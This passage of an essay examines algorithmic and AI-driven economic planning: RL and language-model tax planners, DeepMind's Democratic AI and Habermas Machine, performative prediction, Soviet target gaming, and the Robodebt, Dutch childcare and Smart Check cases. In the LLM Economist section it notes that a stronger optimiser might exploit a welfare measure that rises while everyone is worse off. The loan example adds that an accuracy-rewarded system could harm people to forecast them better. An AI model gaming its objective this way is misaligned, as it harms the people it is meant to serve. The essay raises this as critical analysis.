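Here G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people at or above that income, relative to the average person. The number a describes how incomes are spread at that level and above. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people's earnings respond to the share of an extra dollar they keep. With G at 0.2 and a at 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%. This formula also depends on a value judgement, the choice of G.

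The planner's taxes scored 16% higher than Saez's and, compared with an economy without taxes, produced 47% more equality and 11% less income. In a later version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), which *Science Advances* published in 2022, the gain over Saez was 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. On a different measure, which averages the workers' utilities with more weight on low earners, the gains were 8% and 2%. The researchers also tried a simpler economy in which 100 workers made a single choice and did not trade. The assumptions behind Saez's formula hold there, and the planner's taxes were almost the same as the formula's.

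The planner did better in the larger simulation because the formula assumes that one worker's choices don't affect another's. When the tax rate on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices for these materials fell, so the poorest workers, who sold them, earned less even though their incomes were far below that bracket. An ordinary statistical estimate of the elasticity was about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the formula's best value when comparing it with the planner, so the comparison was fair.

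The choice of measure affected the ranking of the other tax systems. Saez's taxes always beat a version of US federal rates on the utility measure, but often lost to them on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's lead depends on workers having no responses outside the model. The simulated workers could not emigrate, work for undeclared cash or campaign against the tax, but they did learn to pay less by alternating years of high and low earnings.

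### The same game with people

The 2020 study also tested a tax schedule on Americans recruited online, who played in groups of four for real money. Zheng and colleagues had to simplify the game. They removed trading because players found every interface tested for it too hard to use, and they counted only building as labour. Players faced one fixed schedule from the simulations, called "Camelback", which taxed middle incomes heavily, and the planner did not adjust it during play. Because people earned less than the software agents had, the researchers cut the income thresholds to a third.

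In the first batch of 51 games, Camelback scored higher than no taxes on equality times productivity but about the same as Saez's taxes, so the 16% advantage did not clearly carry over to people. In a second batch of 60 games, Zheng and colleagues used a utility measure that gave more weight to players who ended with fewer coins, and Camelback scored higher than all the alternatives.

These totals leave out 14 games in which the group earned less than 1,000 coins. The researchers had seen lost connections and inactive players spoil some games, so they had a reason for the cut-off. But the cut-off could also remove games in which a tax discouraged people from working, which is part of what the experiment was meant to measure.

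Some people blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. The simulated workers had not learned to do this, perhaps because they could profit from trading with the workers they would have blocked.

Zheng and colleagues did not recommend their tax schedule for a real economy. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this kind of research, notes that the original planner set rates above 50% at every income level, and up to 80% on lower incomes. Low earners could still gain overall because they received an equal share of the revenue, but few governments would consider such rates.

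### Letting the players choose by vote

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tried to avoid choosing between equality and productivity by training an algorithm to find the rule that players would vote for.

Four people played an investment game for ten rounds. In each round they received coins and decided how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. In the unequal games, one player received 10 coins a round and the others received between 2 and 8. Suppose three players receive 2 coins and contribute both, while the rich player contributes 5 of their 10. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three standard rules would divide it as follows.

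| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The liberal egalitarian rule rewards effort rather than luck, but it gives the rich player back only 2.5 of the 5 coins they contribute. If the rich player stops contributing, the fund shrinks and each of the others gets 3.2 coins instead of 5.0. A popular rule therefore has to be generous to the poorer players without leading the rich one to stop contributing.

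Training the algorithm required far too many games to use live players, so the researchers used data from about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks that imitated how people played. Another part of the model predicted players' votes from how much they received relative to their starting coins. The algorithm then searched for the rule that won the most simulated votes. The researchers tested that rule on new people and used the results to improve the simulated players.

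The algorithm's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, except that it gave players almost nothing unless they contributed about half their coins. Players tried it and a rival rule for ten rounds each, then voted. The algorithm's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, where three players had 2 coins each, its share against the liberal egalitarian rule was 47.4%, too close to half to show which rule players preferred.

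Koster and colleagues also trained 61 people for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them for each vote they won. New players preferred the algorithm's rule to these human referees by 62.4% to 37.6%. The referees tended to give poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

These results are stronger evidence than a higher score on a measure the researchers invented, because people had experienced both rules and had money at stake when they voted. But the researchers still had to choose majority rule, one vote each, and a pool of online workers from Britain and the United States. They accept that the method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they reject "AI government", in which software makes policy without human intervention. The players didn't know whether a person or an algorithm had designed the rule, so their votes are weak evidence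 of whether they would accept an algorithm's authority.

According to Tacchetti and colleagues, a later project removed the need for researchers to devise rival rules. It started with a random way of dividing the fund, let people vote between two versions, and trained the next version on their votes. After about seven rounds, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

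### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Voting records people's preferences but gives them no chance to persuade each other. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system meant to provide that chance. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that public decisions gain legitimacy from free and reasoned discussion.

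Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting procedure picks the likely winner from the predicted rankings. The members criticise that statement, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

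The Habermas Machine is an adviser, in the sense used earlier. It doesn't check facts, and nobody has to act on the statement it produces. Agreeing on a paragraph about childcare is also easier than agreeing on who will pay for the childcare. But people can read the statement and object to it in plain language, which they can't do with a table of tax rates whose purpose nobody has explained.

### A language model as tax planner

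*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) returned to taxes, but used a language model for both the planner and the workers. Most of the experiments had 100 workers, all played by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The researchers drew each worker's earning power from a distribution fitted to US Census data and gave each worker a short biography, such as that of a 45-year-old teacher who considered taxes a civic duty or a 32-year-old entrepreneur who felt that taxes punished success. At each step, the workers read about their recent results and chose how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week. At the start of each tax year, the planner could move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points.

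The planner tried to maximise

W = u₁/z₁ + u₂/z₂ + … + u₁₀₀/z₁₀₀

where u is a worker's utility, which rises with income after tax and falls with hours worked, and z is the worker's income before tax. Dividing by income gives low earners more weight. An extra unit of utility for someone earning $30,000 counts four times as much as for someone earning $120,000.

Workers who cut their hours also count for more in this measure. Suppose every worker has a utility of 10 and an income of 50, and so adds 0.2 to the score (utility divided by income). If a new tax leads them all to work less, their incomes might fall to 40 and their utilities to 9. Each then adds 0.225, so the score rises although everybody is worse off, which violates Arrow's weak Pareto condition. Karten and colleagues found that incomes before tax stayed stable, so the flaw may not have mattered in their runs, but a stronger optimiser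 might exploit it.

The researchers compared the planner's results with a reference optimum, and found that the length of the tax year made a large difference.

| Steps in a tax year | Steps in the whole run | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 90.0% |

Workers took about 120 steps to adjust to a tax change. When tax years were shorter than that, the planner evaluated taxes before workers had finished adjusting. The runs with short years were also shorter overall, but this probably doesn't explain their worse results, because the 256-step run did much better than the 8-step run with fewer tax years (about 23, compared with about 39). Real people may need years to retrain or move house, so a government that waited for them to adjust would have to leave a long time between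 experiments.

The planner's instructions also affected its results. In one test, it reached 84.9% of the optimum when instructed both to try new taxes and to settle on good ones, but only 63.0% without the instruction to settle. Larger models did better, and GPT-4o reached 98.2% in a separate comparison. The models of 2026 could therefore probably search this small set of tax rates very well.

Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that the planner achieves higher welfare than Saez's method, but in their introduction they write that it achieves similar welfare. Their main results fully support neither claim. With seven brackets, the planner's taxes raised welfare by 93% over US federal rates, while the Saez schedule raised it by 114%. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler test with three brackets. Overall, the researchers put the planner within 10–35% of the Saez optimum.

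For the seven-bracket comparison, the researchers could not estimate a single elasticity, so they produced the "Saez" schedule by starting from the planner's own taxes, trying small changes, and keeping the best result. The comparison therefore shows that a better schedule existed close to the planner's, but it is not quite a test of a language model against a formula.

The 93% gain over US rates also calls for some caution. In that test, workers lost utility whenever the language model classified them as dissatisfied with their taxes, and the researchers made the penalty so large that one badly set bracket could halve a worker's utility. Part of the gain may therefore reflect a small model's predictions about which taxes entrepreneurs and teachers resent.

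### A planner told to build the best society

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used language models in a simulation of 50 households over 120 months. The households decided how much to work and spend, and prices, wages and interest rates changed in response. The researchers scored each tax system by multiplying equality by productivity, this time measured as average wealth. Their planner had no clear advantage over Saez's taxes or US federal rates for the first 40 months, but generally scored higher after that. Inflation under the planner was about 8%, higher than under Saez's taxes. With GPT-4o as the planner, the score dipped slightly after month 100.

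The planner's prompt included recent figures for equality and productivity, but the instruction was to build the society "that you consider best", not to maximise the product of the two. This left part of the choice of goal to the model. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage over rigid and contentious welfare calculations. But the model still has to trade equality against wealth, and nobody can inspect how it weighs them, as they could with a written formula.

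TaxAgent and *The AI Economist* also disagree about how taxes affect productivity. An economy without taxes was the most productive system in *The AI Economist* and the least productive in TaxAgent. The papers define productivity differently, which may explain part of the difference, but the rules of each simulated economy matter too. A government's conclusion about how taxes affect output could therefore depend on which paper it relied on.

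### Whether simulated citizens behave like people

Democratic AI provides the best direct evidence on this. Koster and colleagues trained a second algorithm the same way as the first, but with simulated players who learned to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When the starting coins were unequal, the second algorithm gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. This should have won a majority, but in the real games the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. Across all the games, 57.2% of 736 people preferred the rule trained on imitations of human play. When everyone started with the same number of coins, the two rules did about equally well.

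A designer who relies on imitation needs an accurate model of people to find a good rule, but can't collect data on how people behave under that rule until it exists. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a paradox, and economists know a version of it as the Lucas critique. Imitation also tends to miss tipping points. Few people bought telephones until enough others had them, and a model trained on the early years would have predicted slow growth. People who know that an algorithm is learning from their choices may also change their behaviour to influence the rule.

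Language models could help with situations that nobody has data on, because their training text describes so many others. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model's answers to a standard social survey matched each person's about 85% as well as the person's own answers two weeks later did. This impressive result drew on long interviews with real people, whereas Karten and colleagues' simulated workers had only a paragraph of invented biography. In another 2024 study, James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer political survey questions as various kinds of American. The averages were close to real ones, but the answers varied too little, and small changes in wording could alter the results. Too little variation is a serious flaw in a model of taxpayers, since a few unusual people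 can account for much of the tax avoidance or protest.

Neither Karten and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their taxes on people, so the gains they report are only for software agents. Their planners might still produce useful proposals. The experiments with people lasted minutes and involved small sums, so nobody had to decide whether to have a child, care for a parent or leave the country. If the widow in the housing example played the investment game, her payout would not measure whether her neighbour still knocked each morning.

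The algorithms also had very little to design. They chose a few tax rates or a way to divide a fund, while the researchers decided who took part, what participants could own and what counted as success. Karten and colleagues went a little further and let workers elect a new planner every tax year. With 100 workers, leadership changed almost every year, and welfare rose when a good tax schedule won and drifted when a poor one did. With only three workers, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. A constitution might have protected that worker, but the planner could change only the tax rates.

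## Putting a design into effect: how people respond

Planners usually base their model of how people respond, the f in W(f(r, s)), on records of how people behaved before the plan existed. Once officials announce the plan, people have reasons to behave differently. Suppose few households in the town take in elderly relatives, and officials decide to give bigger flats to bigger households. Judging by last year's figures, the rule would cost very little. But when families hear about it, some will invite a grandmother to move in, and others will register her at their address while she still lives in her own home.

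In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas turned this problem into a general objection to the forecasting models that governments then used. Economists fitted those models to past data, for example on how much firms invest at different tax rates. The Lucas critique is that the relationships in such data reflect decisions people made under the old policy, so they may change when the policy does. One of his examples was a tax credit for buying machinery. Firms that think the credit is permanent have no reason to hurry, while firms that expect it to end next year will buy now. Economists therefore can't learn much about the effect of a temporary credit from data on a permanent one.

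Lucas proposed modelling people's aims and the technology available to them, which a new policy should not change, and working out their responses from those. This only helps if the model describes those aims correctly. In the investment game described earlier, a rule designed for purely selfish players could work badly with real people. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the research on Lucas's critique in 1995 and found little evidence that it mattered much in practice. But most of that research concerned changes to one policy in a familiar economy, and a complete design would change nearly all the rules at once.

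The psychologist Donald Campbell, also writing in 1976, worried more about the records themselves. Campbell's law holds that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure they create to corrupt it, and the more the number distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. He cited the police in Washington, who were under political pressure to reduce serious crime. Thefts of goods worth $50 or more counted as serious, and officers began to value more stolen goods at just under $50. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to a measure under optimisation, and Campbell added that the work being measured suffers too, as when teachers drill pupils for a test and neglect everything else.

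### When a model changes its own data

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they forecast. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea almost a century to work on economic forecasting. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that people would react to a published forecast and so make it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a correct public forecast can exist if people's reactions change smoothly with it.

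The usual response to changing data is to fit the model again. Let θ stand for the numbers inside the model, and D(θ) for the data people produce while that model is in use. In each round the bank chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ),

where the loss measures the model's errors. A model is stable if refitting it would return the same model.

Suppose 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would default if everyone paid the same rate. The bank then sets rates by predicted risk. Each percentage point of predicted risk above 50% raises the true risk by a fifth of a point, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. The bank predicts 70% for the riskier group, and 74% default. It refits the model and predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further refitting, the predictions settle at 75% for the riskier group and 25% for the safer one. These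 match the actual default rates, so the bank sees no error in its data, even though five in every hundred of the riskier borrowers default because of the model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting always settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- **ε** is the sensitivity of people's behaviour. It limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in θ. The distance between two sets of data is the least average distance one would have to move the points to turn one set into the other.
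- **γ** is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best one. With a large γ, the data point clearly to one model.
- **β** limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this number is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. If it is 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds, or 66 years for a government that revises its rules once a year.

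When ε is too large, refitting may never settle. Suppose every driver avoids a bridge if the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and otherwise takes it. After a forecast of a jam the bridge is empty, so the refitted model predicts a clear road, and the next day everyone takes the bridge and gets stuck. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example in which the predictions alternate forever and no stable model exists.

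Meeting the condition guarantees that a system will settle, but a system that fails to meet it may settle too. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, under a slightly different assumption about how the data respond, refitting can settle even when the loss lacks the regular shape that γ requires. The assumption that the same model always produces the same behaviour is harder to accept for a whole society. Taxpayers know more ways around a rule after ten years than they did in the first year, and even the simulated workers in the *LLM Economist* took time to adjust.

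A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one. In the loan example, the bank would minimise its average squared error by predicting that 83% of the riskier group will default, although only 77% then would. The high prediction pushes more of the group into default, which makes the group easier to predict. A planner who rewarded a system for accuracy alone could therefore end up harming people to forecast them better. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives a related warning that predictability favours control, which someone may attempt by manipulating behaviour.

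### Soviet targets and the managers who met them

Soviet ministries set factories' targets mainly for quantity, in tonnes, metres or the total value of output, and a manager's bonus depended on reaching the target. For *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the economist Joseph Berliner interviewed former managers and engineers who had left the country. They described asking for more materials than they needed, hiding some of what the factory could produce, and making whatever products filled the quota most easily.

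In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in public that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan counted their output in tonnes. His complaint is better evidence than the famous story of a factory meeting its target with a single gigantic nail, which comes from a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*.

Alexei Larionov, the party leader in Ryazan province, promised to triple the province's meat deliveries to the state in 1959. Officials met the promise of 150,000 tonnes by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, taking villagers' animals, and buying meat in other provinces. Ryazan then pledged 180,000 tonnes for 1960 and delivered about 30,000. The record for 1959 was partly false, but much of the meat was real, and the province had destroyed its herds to produce it.

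Honest success was also risky, because planners used this year's output to set next year's target. The economist Martin Weitzman modelled this "ratchet" in 1980. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of b for each tonne above the target, and planners raise the next target by a fraction λ of the excess. If r is the rate at which the manager discounts future income, an extra tonne today is really worth

b × r/(r + λ).

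With λ at 0.5, an extra tonne this year raises the target by half a tonne next year, a quarter of a tonne the year after, and so on. If r is 0.1, the manager keeps only a sixth of the apparent bonus after subtracting the future bonuses lost to higher targets. A sensible manager would therefore beat the target slightly and hide the factory's spare capacity, so the factory would appear in the planners' data to be working close to its limit.

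A better algorithm could detect that a factory's output always ends up just above its target. It would still depend on information from people who lose by revealing how much the factory could produce, which was Hayek's objection to Lange. Planners could promise not to change targets for several years, but they would have to keep that promise even after discovering that a target was far too low.

A target can be useful even when people game it. In the early 2000s the English government threatened hospital managers with dismissal if patients waited too long. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood documented widespread gaming of health targets in that period, including altered records of ambulance response times. But Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which had no such regime, and found that long waits for treatment fell faster in England. The government wanted shorter waits,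 so even a manager who cared only about the target had some reason to treat people sooner.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held mostly annual figures, so the system divided annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year, truthfully reports no income for that period, and earns A$26,000 in the other half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so the agency demands repayment of benefits she was entitled to. An expert who reported to the later royal commission explains in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

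According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Many of these people paid money they did not owe, and their payments looked the same in the accounts as payments from people who did owe money.

Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the scheme automated an existing process to raise as many cases in a week as the department had usually raised in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in the online phase. Officials had therefore removed the people most likely to notice that a debt made no sense.

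Recipients noticed, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that many tribunal decisions struck down the averaging, but the scheme continued. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019. BTW Media notes that the government conceded in Deanna Amato's case that year that averaging could not lawfully establish her debt, so the court never ruled on the whole scheme after a contested trial.

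The error continued for three years after it became widely known because the people running the scheme wanted the savings and some of them hid its legal problems. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the inquiry, quotes the commissioner as finding "dishonesty and collusion". In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared four others. One had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing a Cabinet submission in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017 (NACC, 2026). A more accurate algorithm would have prevented the false debts, but these officials had reasons not to ask for one.

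In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The royal commission had recommended publishing the rules behind automated decisions and giving an independent body the power to audit them. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that in November 2026 the government still had no date for draft legislation. In the same article, the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, warns that a tool that decides how much home care older people receive often underestimates their needs, and that assessors may not correct the result.

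### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which handles parents' claims for childcare benefit, used a risk model to choose which claims to check more closely. In 2020 the country's data protection authority found that one of the model's risk indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. A separate anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. Officials also applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove they had paid a few hundred euros of their own share might have to repay all of it.

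The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation. Parents, a lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists kept pressing the issue, and the scale of the scandal began to become public in 2019. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

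The committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. Parents who asked for their files got pages with much of the text blacked out. They could not see why officials suspected them, so they could not show that the suspicion was wrong.

The model only selected claims for checking, though people often call this an algorithm scandal. A missing receipt became a ruinous debt because of the law and how officials applied it. Removing the nationality indicator from the model would have spread the harm more fairly without making the debts any smaller.

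### Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and wanted to avoid mistakes of this kind. The program would score each welfare application using 15 pieces of information, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, it promised that one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate, and a third would decide.

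The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on recent applications, with no effect on the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, later obtained the model and summary data. Whether the model was fair depended on which question about fairness one asked.

| Measure, first version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
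| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The city chose the third, so that the same share of each group would be investigated needlessly. That choice cannot also satisfy the fourth measure, because in these data about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would still flag 26% of the blameless Dutch applicants and 34% of the blameless non-Dutch ones. Choosing between these measures means choosing a goal, and the city had to do that before the program could be "fair".

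Engineers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. Applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities became about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the revised model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

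The excess of flags is fairly easy to explain. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious. Among ordinary applicants, caseworkers flagged only about 7%. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. It also warns that the city could not fully reproduce its own results. Refitting Smart Check on the pilot's investigations might have created a new problem, because the new data would have come mainly from people the model had selected.

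The city found these errors within months because it had decided beforehand what to measure. The team wanted another year of testing, but the responsible official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. This was unusually good practice, but the city had gone ahead with the project over the objections of a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. The council had argued since early 2022 that the project was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Smart Check ended because it failed the city's tests, which left open the council's question of whether the city should profile applicants at all.

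### How human officials compare

Defenders of algorithmic government can fairly say that dividing by 26 is not artificial intelligence. A capable planner would know that students work in the summer, and Smart Check was a small model with 15 inputs. All three cases also involve the search for fraud and overpayments, where officials start out suspicious and the people affected have little money or influence. Royal commissions rarely investigate systems that work well, so we cannot use these cases to estimate how often automation fails. They are much better evidence of what happens when the state uses its power to collect debts on the basis of an error, and a more capable planner would have more of that power.

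Human officials make mistakes too. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. More than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. After dropping Smart Check, the city went back to these caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant quoted in the Pulitzer Center article, asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people, and noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. I think he is right that the old process needed the same scrutiny.

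In the wider evidence, statistical methods are often more accurate than human judgement. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly of medical and psychological judgements, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have jailed about 42% fewer defendants with no increase in missed court appearances. But they used past records, so they had to estimate how the defendants whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released.

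Caseworkers and programs differ in how their errors spread as well as in how accurate they are. A harsh caseworker wrongs only the applicants they handle, and a colleague may decide a similar case differently. A program can repeat one error across every case, as Robodebt did to hundreds of thousands of people. But a single rule is easier to correct, since changing one line of code can help everyone at once, whereas retraining a thousand caseworkers takes years. This advantage matters little unless someone with the power to change the rule wants to change it.

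Officials also respond to algorithms in ways that designers do not expect. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their decisions at first, but releases rose only slightly, and within a few years they had largely returned to their old habits.

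## Correcting mistakes: whole redesign against piecemeal reform

Amsterdam could drop Smart Check easily because the city had changed only one procedure and the old one still worked. Popper wanted most reform to be this easy to undo. His examples of piecemeal engineering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* include unemployment insurance, arbitration courts and budgets meant to counter a depression.

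Popper makes several separate arguments against rebuilding everything at once, mostly in chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). An algorithm might answer one of them without answering the others.

### Finding out which change did what

In a passage that the economics website Econlib quotes at length, Popper's piecemeal engineer avoids reforms so complex that it becomes "impossible for him to disentangle causes and effects". Suppose the town changes rents, school places, bus routes, benefits and building rules in the same year, and 300 more families than usual move away. If the effects simply add up, the planners know only that

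e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅ = 300,

which is one equation with five unknowns. If the reforms also affect one another, there are 31 unknowns, one for each combination. The planners can't tell which reform to repeal, so they improvise. Popper called this "unplanned planning", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, and he expected more of it the larger the change.

The argument for piecemeal reform is weaker where there are many places to compare. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in 1926 that farm researchers should vary several things at once across their plots. With three reforms and eight similar towns, each town can try a different combination. Each reform is then present in four towns and absent in four, so all eight help measure its effect. A national planner's difficulty therefore comes more from having only one nation than from making many changes.

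People can also learn that a whole system has failed without knowing which part caused the failure. By 1989 East Germans could see that West Germany was richer and freer than their own country. That comparison was enough for anyone who wanted to abandon the system, but anyone who hoped to repair it also needed to know which parts to change.

Small trials can mislead as well. In a French experiment that Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, young jobseekers who received extra help found work sooner, but partly by taking jobs that other jobseekers would have got. A pilot that just compared jobseekers with and without help in one town would have overstated the benefit. The researchers discovered this because they varied the share of jobseekers offered help across 235 areas.

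Econlib questions piecemeal reform more broadly, arguing that American health care grew out of this method, as each fix created problems that led to another fix. It takes this history from *We've Got You Covered* (2023), in which the economists Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein propose rebuilding the system from scratch, though Econlib finds their proposals unconvincing. It adds that trial and error works well in "kind" environments, where feedback is quick and accurate and the rules stay the same, but that social policy is usually a "wicked" environment, where feedback is slow or misleading.

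But much of that history lacks the step Popper cared about most, careful comparison of results with expectations. When Oregon did use a lottery in 2008 to allocate places in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, Finkelstein, Katherine Baicker and colleagues could measure the effects. After about two years, the winners had less medical debt and less depression, but no clear improvement in blood pressure or cholesterol. Wicked environments make it harder to learn from a complete redesign too, so they are a poor reason to prefer one.

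### Whether anyone can complain

A long reconstruction disrupts many people's lives, so its leaders will hear constant complaints and have to ignore most of them. Popper thought they would inevitably silence the useful complaints along with the rest. *The Politics of Democracy* quotes his line that a blueprint for a whole society "demands a strong centralized rule of a few". When those few silence complaints, they lose the information they need to correct their mistakes.

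China's Great Leap Forward fits this closely. In 1957 the government began punishing hundreds of thousands of critics as "rightists". The following year it moved peasants into communes, and local officials, afraid to report failure, claimed enormous harvests. The state then took grain based on those claims. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him, and the famine lasted until 1961. Most estimates of the death toll are between 15 and 45 million.

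China's later reforms are harder for Popper to explain. The National Interest's *Popper's Return Engagement* describes a 1987 conference in Wuhan at which three Chinese scholars told the leadership that they had given up utopian for piecemeal engineering, without mentioning what Popper said about closed societies. In economic policy, they had a point. The government let some villages try household farming and opened a few special economic zones before extending either policy. It could count harvests and exports without a free press because its leaders now wanted accurate figures. But it kept its one-child policy from 1980 until 2015, years after Chinese demographers had begun calling for change. An authoritarian government can evidently learn by experiment, at least where its leaders are willing to hear bad news.

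Large reforms do not always need a dictator. The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, points to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and to the British government of Clement Attlee, which created the National Health Service and nationalised coal, railways and steel between 1945 and 1951. Voters then removed Attlee. The Conservatives kept the health service and sold most of the steel industry, so the country could reverse one part of a large programme and keep another. But freedom to complain is not always enough to get mistakes corrected, since Robodebt survived three years of public criticism.

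### Agreeing on evils

Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, argues that "there is no scientific way of choosing between two ends". An engineer can use physics to work out how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not to decide which to build. If two groups have different ideal societies, neither can prove the other wrong, and their dispute will resemble a religious one. A utopian planner therefore has to win over rivals or crush them.

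The step from disagreement to violence is too quick, because people who disagree about ends usually vote or compromise. Compromise becomes difficult when a plan requires everyone to keep the same aim for decades, so the argument depends on Popper's claim about time, discussed below.

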